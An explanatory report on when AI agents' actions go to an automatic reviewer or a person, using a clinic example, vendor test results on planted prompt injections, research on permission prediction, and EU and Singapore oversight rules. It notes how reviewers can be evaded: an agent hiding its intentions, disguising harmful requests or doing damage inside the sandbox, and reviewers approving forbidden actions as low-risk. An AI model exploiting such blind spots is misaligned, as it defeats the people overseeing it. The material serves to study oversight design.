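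OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer can see tool outputs and the messages the agent shows to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The software interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can refuse again.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system does not defend against an agent that hides its intentions. Such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer wouldn't see it.

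Anthropic commissioned a comparison of how well the two products resist instructions that attackers plant in web pages and other content. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. Most of the difference came from the agents themselves rather than from Anthropic's decision to hide tool outputs, since only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without any reviewer.

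### Predicting what a person would allow

An automatic reviewer could also try to learn how a particular person makes decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an imagined assistant could share in various situations. They combined each person's earlier answers with those of similar people to predict further choices. The predictions were right 85.1 per cent of the time overall, and high-confidence predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time. Without any earlier answers from the person, accuracy was 66.9 per cent.

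This could spare the clinic's manager many small questions about her preferences, but a system could predict her answer correctly and still make a bad decision. The participants often gave the assistant too much or too little permission, and a system trained on their choices would learn those mistakes. On Claude Code's command prompts, a predictor that always chose "allow" would match users' answers 97 per cent of the time while letting through every dangerous command.

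### When the agent and the reviewer make the same mistake

The dangerous actions that reach a reviewer are often ones the agent has misjudged. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action in 1 task in 1,000, and the reviewer misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through in 1 task in 10,000. If the reviewer shares the agent's mistake half the time and misses 10 per cent of the rest, one gets through in about 1 task in 1,800.

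The risk that the reviewer will share the agent's errors is greatest when both use the same model, as they did in Yang and colleagues' test of Qwen Code. Anthropic's March results are weak evidence of shared errors. Its reviewer missed 17 per cent of dangerous actions that a real agent had attempted, but only 5.7 per cent of invented data leaks. However, the two sets involved different kinds of danger, and there were only 52 real cases.

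Using another company's model as the reviewer might help with errors of judgement, but it can't supply information that both models lack. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions under the original requests. Even the setting that best separated forbidden actions from permitted ones missed 29 per cent of the forbidden actions and blocked 30 per cent of the permitted ones. The manager is more independent than another model if she brings knowledge of her own, such as what she meant or what she learned by phoning the supplier. If she relies on the agent's summary, she may repeat its mistake.

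### Who answers for an automatic approval?

Suppose the automatic reviewer approves an advance payment to Harlow Medical, and Harlow turns out to be a fraud. The manager never saw the request, and neither the agent nor the reviewer can repay the money or lose a job over it.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations to assign responsibility before they deploy an agent, and to specify in contracts what outside suppliers are responsible for. One organisation described in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) makes the owner of each use of AI accountable for it, including for ensuring enough human oversight. Hsu and colleagues propose naming an accountable owner in the record that identifies each deployed agent.

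At the clinic this would probably be the owner, who decides which payments may go ahead without a person's approval. She should answer for that decision even though she didn't approve the payment to Harlow. To do so properly, she needs to know how often the reviewer misses dangerous payments, and she needs the power to change the rules.

The clinic could instead send every payment to the manager so that somebody is always to blame. But if she doesn't have time to check them all, she would be taking responsibility for decisions the agent had in effect made.

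### What official rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI in some products that EU safety law already covers. A system that only orders gloves would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. It does not generally require a person to approve each action. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

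These duties do not apply yet because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not change much, since developers who had heard of problems with agents were more likely than others to approve some actions without close review. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law's focus on providers, because the bias also depends on the context in which people use a system. For example, a provider can warn the clinic's manager about the bias but can't give the manager more time to read requests.

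Singapore's framework, which is guidance rather than law, deals with agents more directly. The government launched it in January 2026, and IMDA updated it in May and June. The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour (such as a delivery route twice as long as the median), and anything the user has chosen to reserve. IMDA also advises refusing new actions by default when no approval policy covers them, which is close to the novelty rule.

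The framework recommends checking the approvers too, by tracking how often they reject or change an action and how long they take. A low rejection rate doesn't prove that the approvers are careless, so an organisation would still need to plant test requests to interpret the rate.

In April 2026, US federal banking agencies issued new guidance on managing the risks of models. Hsu and colleagues note that it does not cover generative or agentic AI.

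### When a person should decide

When the concern is danger, a person should usually review an action after the automatic reviewer has allowed it, not in its place. The reviewer caught far more of the dangerous commands than Anthropic's 1,053 testers did, so replacing it with a person could make the clinic less safe. The value of asking her as well is

chance that the action is dangerous × reviewer's miss rate × share of the remaining dangers she catches × loss.

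Suppose 1 in 1,000 first payments to new suppliers is fraudulent and the automatic reviewer misses 11 per cent of the frauds. If reading a request costs $1 of the manager's time, asking her is worthwhile when the figure below is more than $1.

| Possible loss | Value if she catches 60% of what the reviewer missed | Value if she catches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $0.13 | $0.01 |
| $50,000 | $3.30 | $0.28 |
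| $1 million | $66 | $5.50 |

Anthropic's testers managed roughly the same 5 per cent on the commands that its reviewer allowed. With an approver like that, a possible $50,000 loss doesn't justify asking for her approval. The clinic would do better to improve how she reviews requests, or to cap the payment.

The size of the loss depends on whether anyone can reverse the action, so making an action reversible is often better than asking someone to approve it. If the agent archives duplicate patient contacts for 90 days instead of deleting them, the clinic can restore them, and the automatic reviewer can handle the decision.

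Effects on other people are a separate reason to ask for human approval, because the user may have no right to accept a risk for them. An automatic reviewer can mistake low risk for permission. When Yang and colleagues stated the rules, Codex's reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them. Nearly all of its explanations described the effects as small or reversible. But deleting a colleague's file requires the colleague's permission, even if the file is small. The request also has to reach the right person. The clinic's manager, for example, can't consent for a patient.

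Some decisions need a person because they depend on values. Suppose two patients with equally urgent needs want the last appointment of the day, and one has waited longer while the other has travelled further. An automatic reviewer could predict whom the doctor would choose, but it has no authority to decide whether waiting time or distance travelled matters more. The doctor should make that choice, or set a rule in advance that both patients could accept as fair.

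The clinic could divide its decisions like this:

| Action | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual gloves within the weekly budget | Software rule | Familiar and limited |
| Move duplicate contacts to a 90-day archive | Automatic reviewer | Staff can restore them |
| Pay a new supplier a large sum in advance | Reviewer, then the manager | A large loss that may be permanent |
| Choose between two urgent patients | Doctor | A value judgement that affects other people |
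| Send the whole patient list to an outside company | Nobody, because software refuses it | An absolute ban |

The agent should also ask when nobody has said whether it may do something. If the manager answers only "allow", the reviewer will still have no rule to apply next time. An answer such as "pay in advance only if we've used the firm for a year, and never more than $500" gives the reviewer a rule to check the next payment against.
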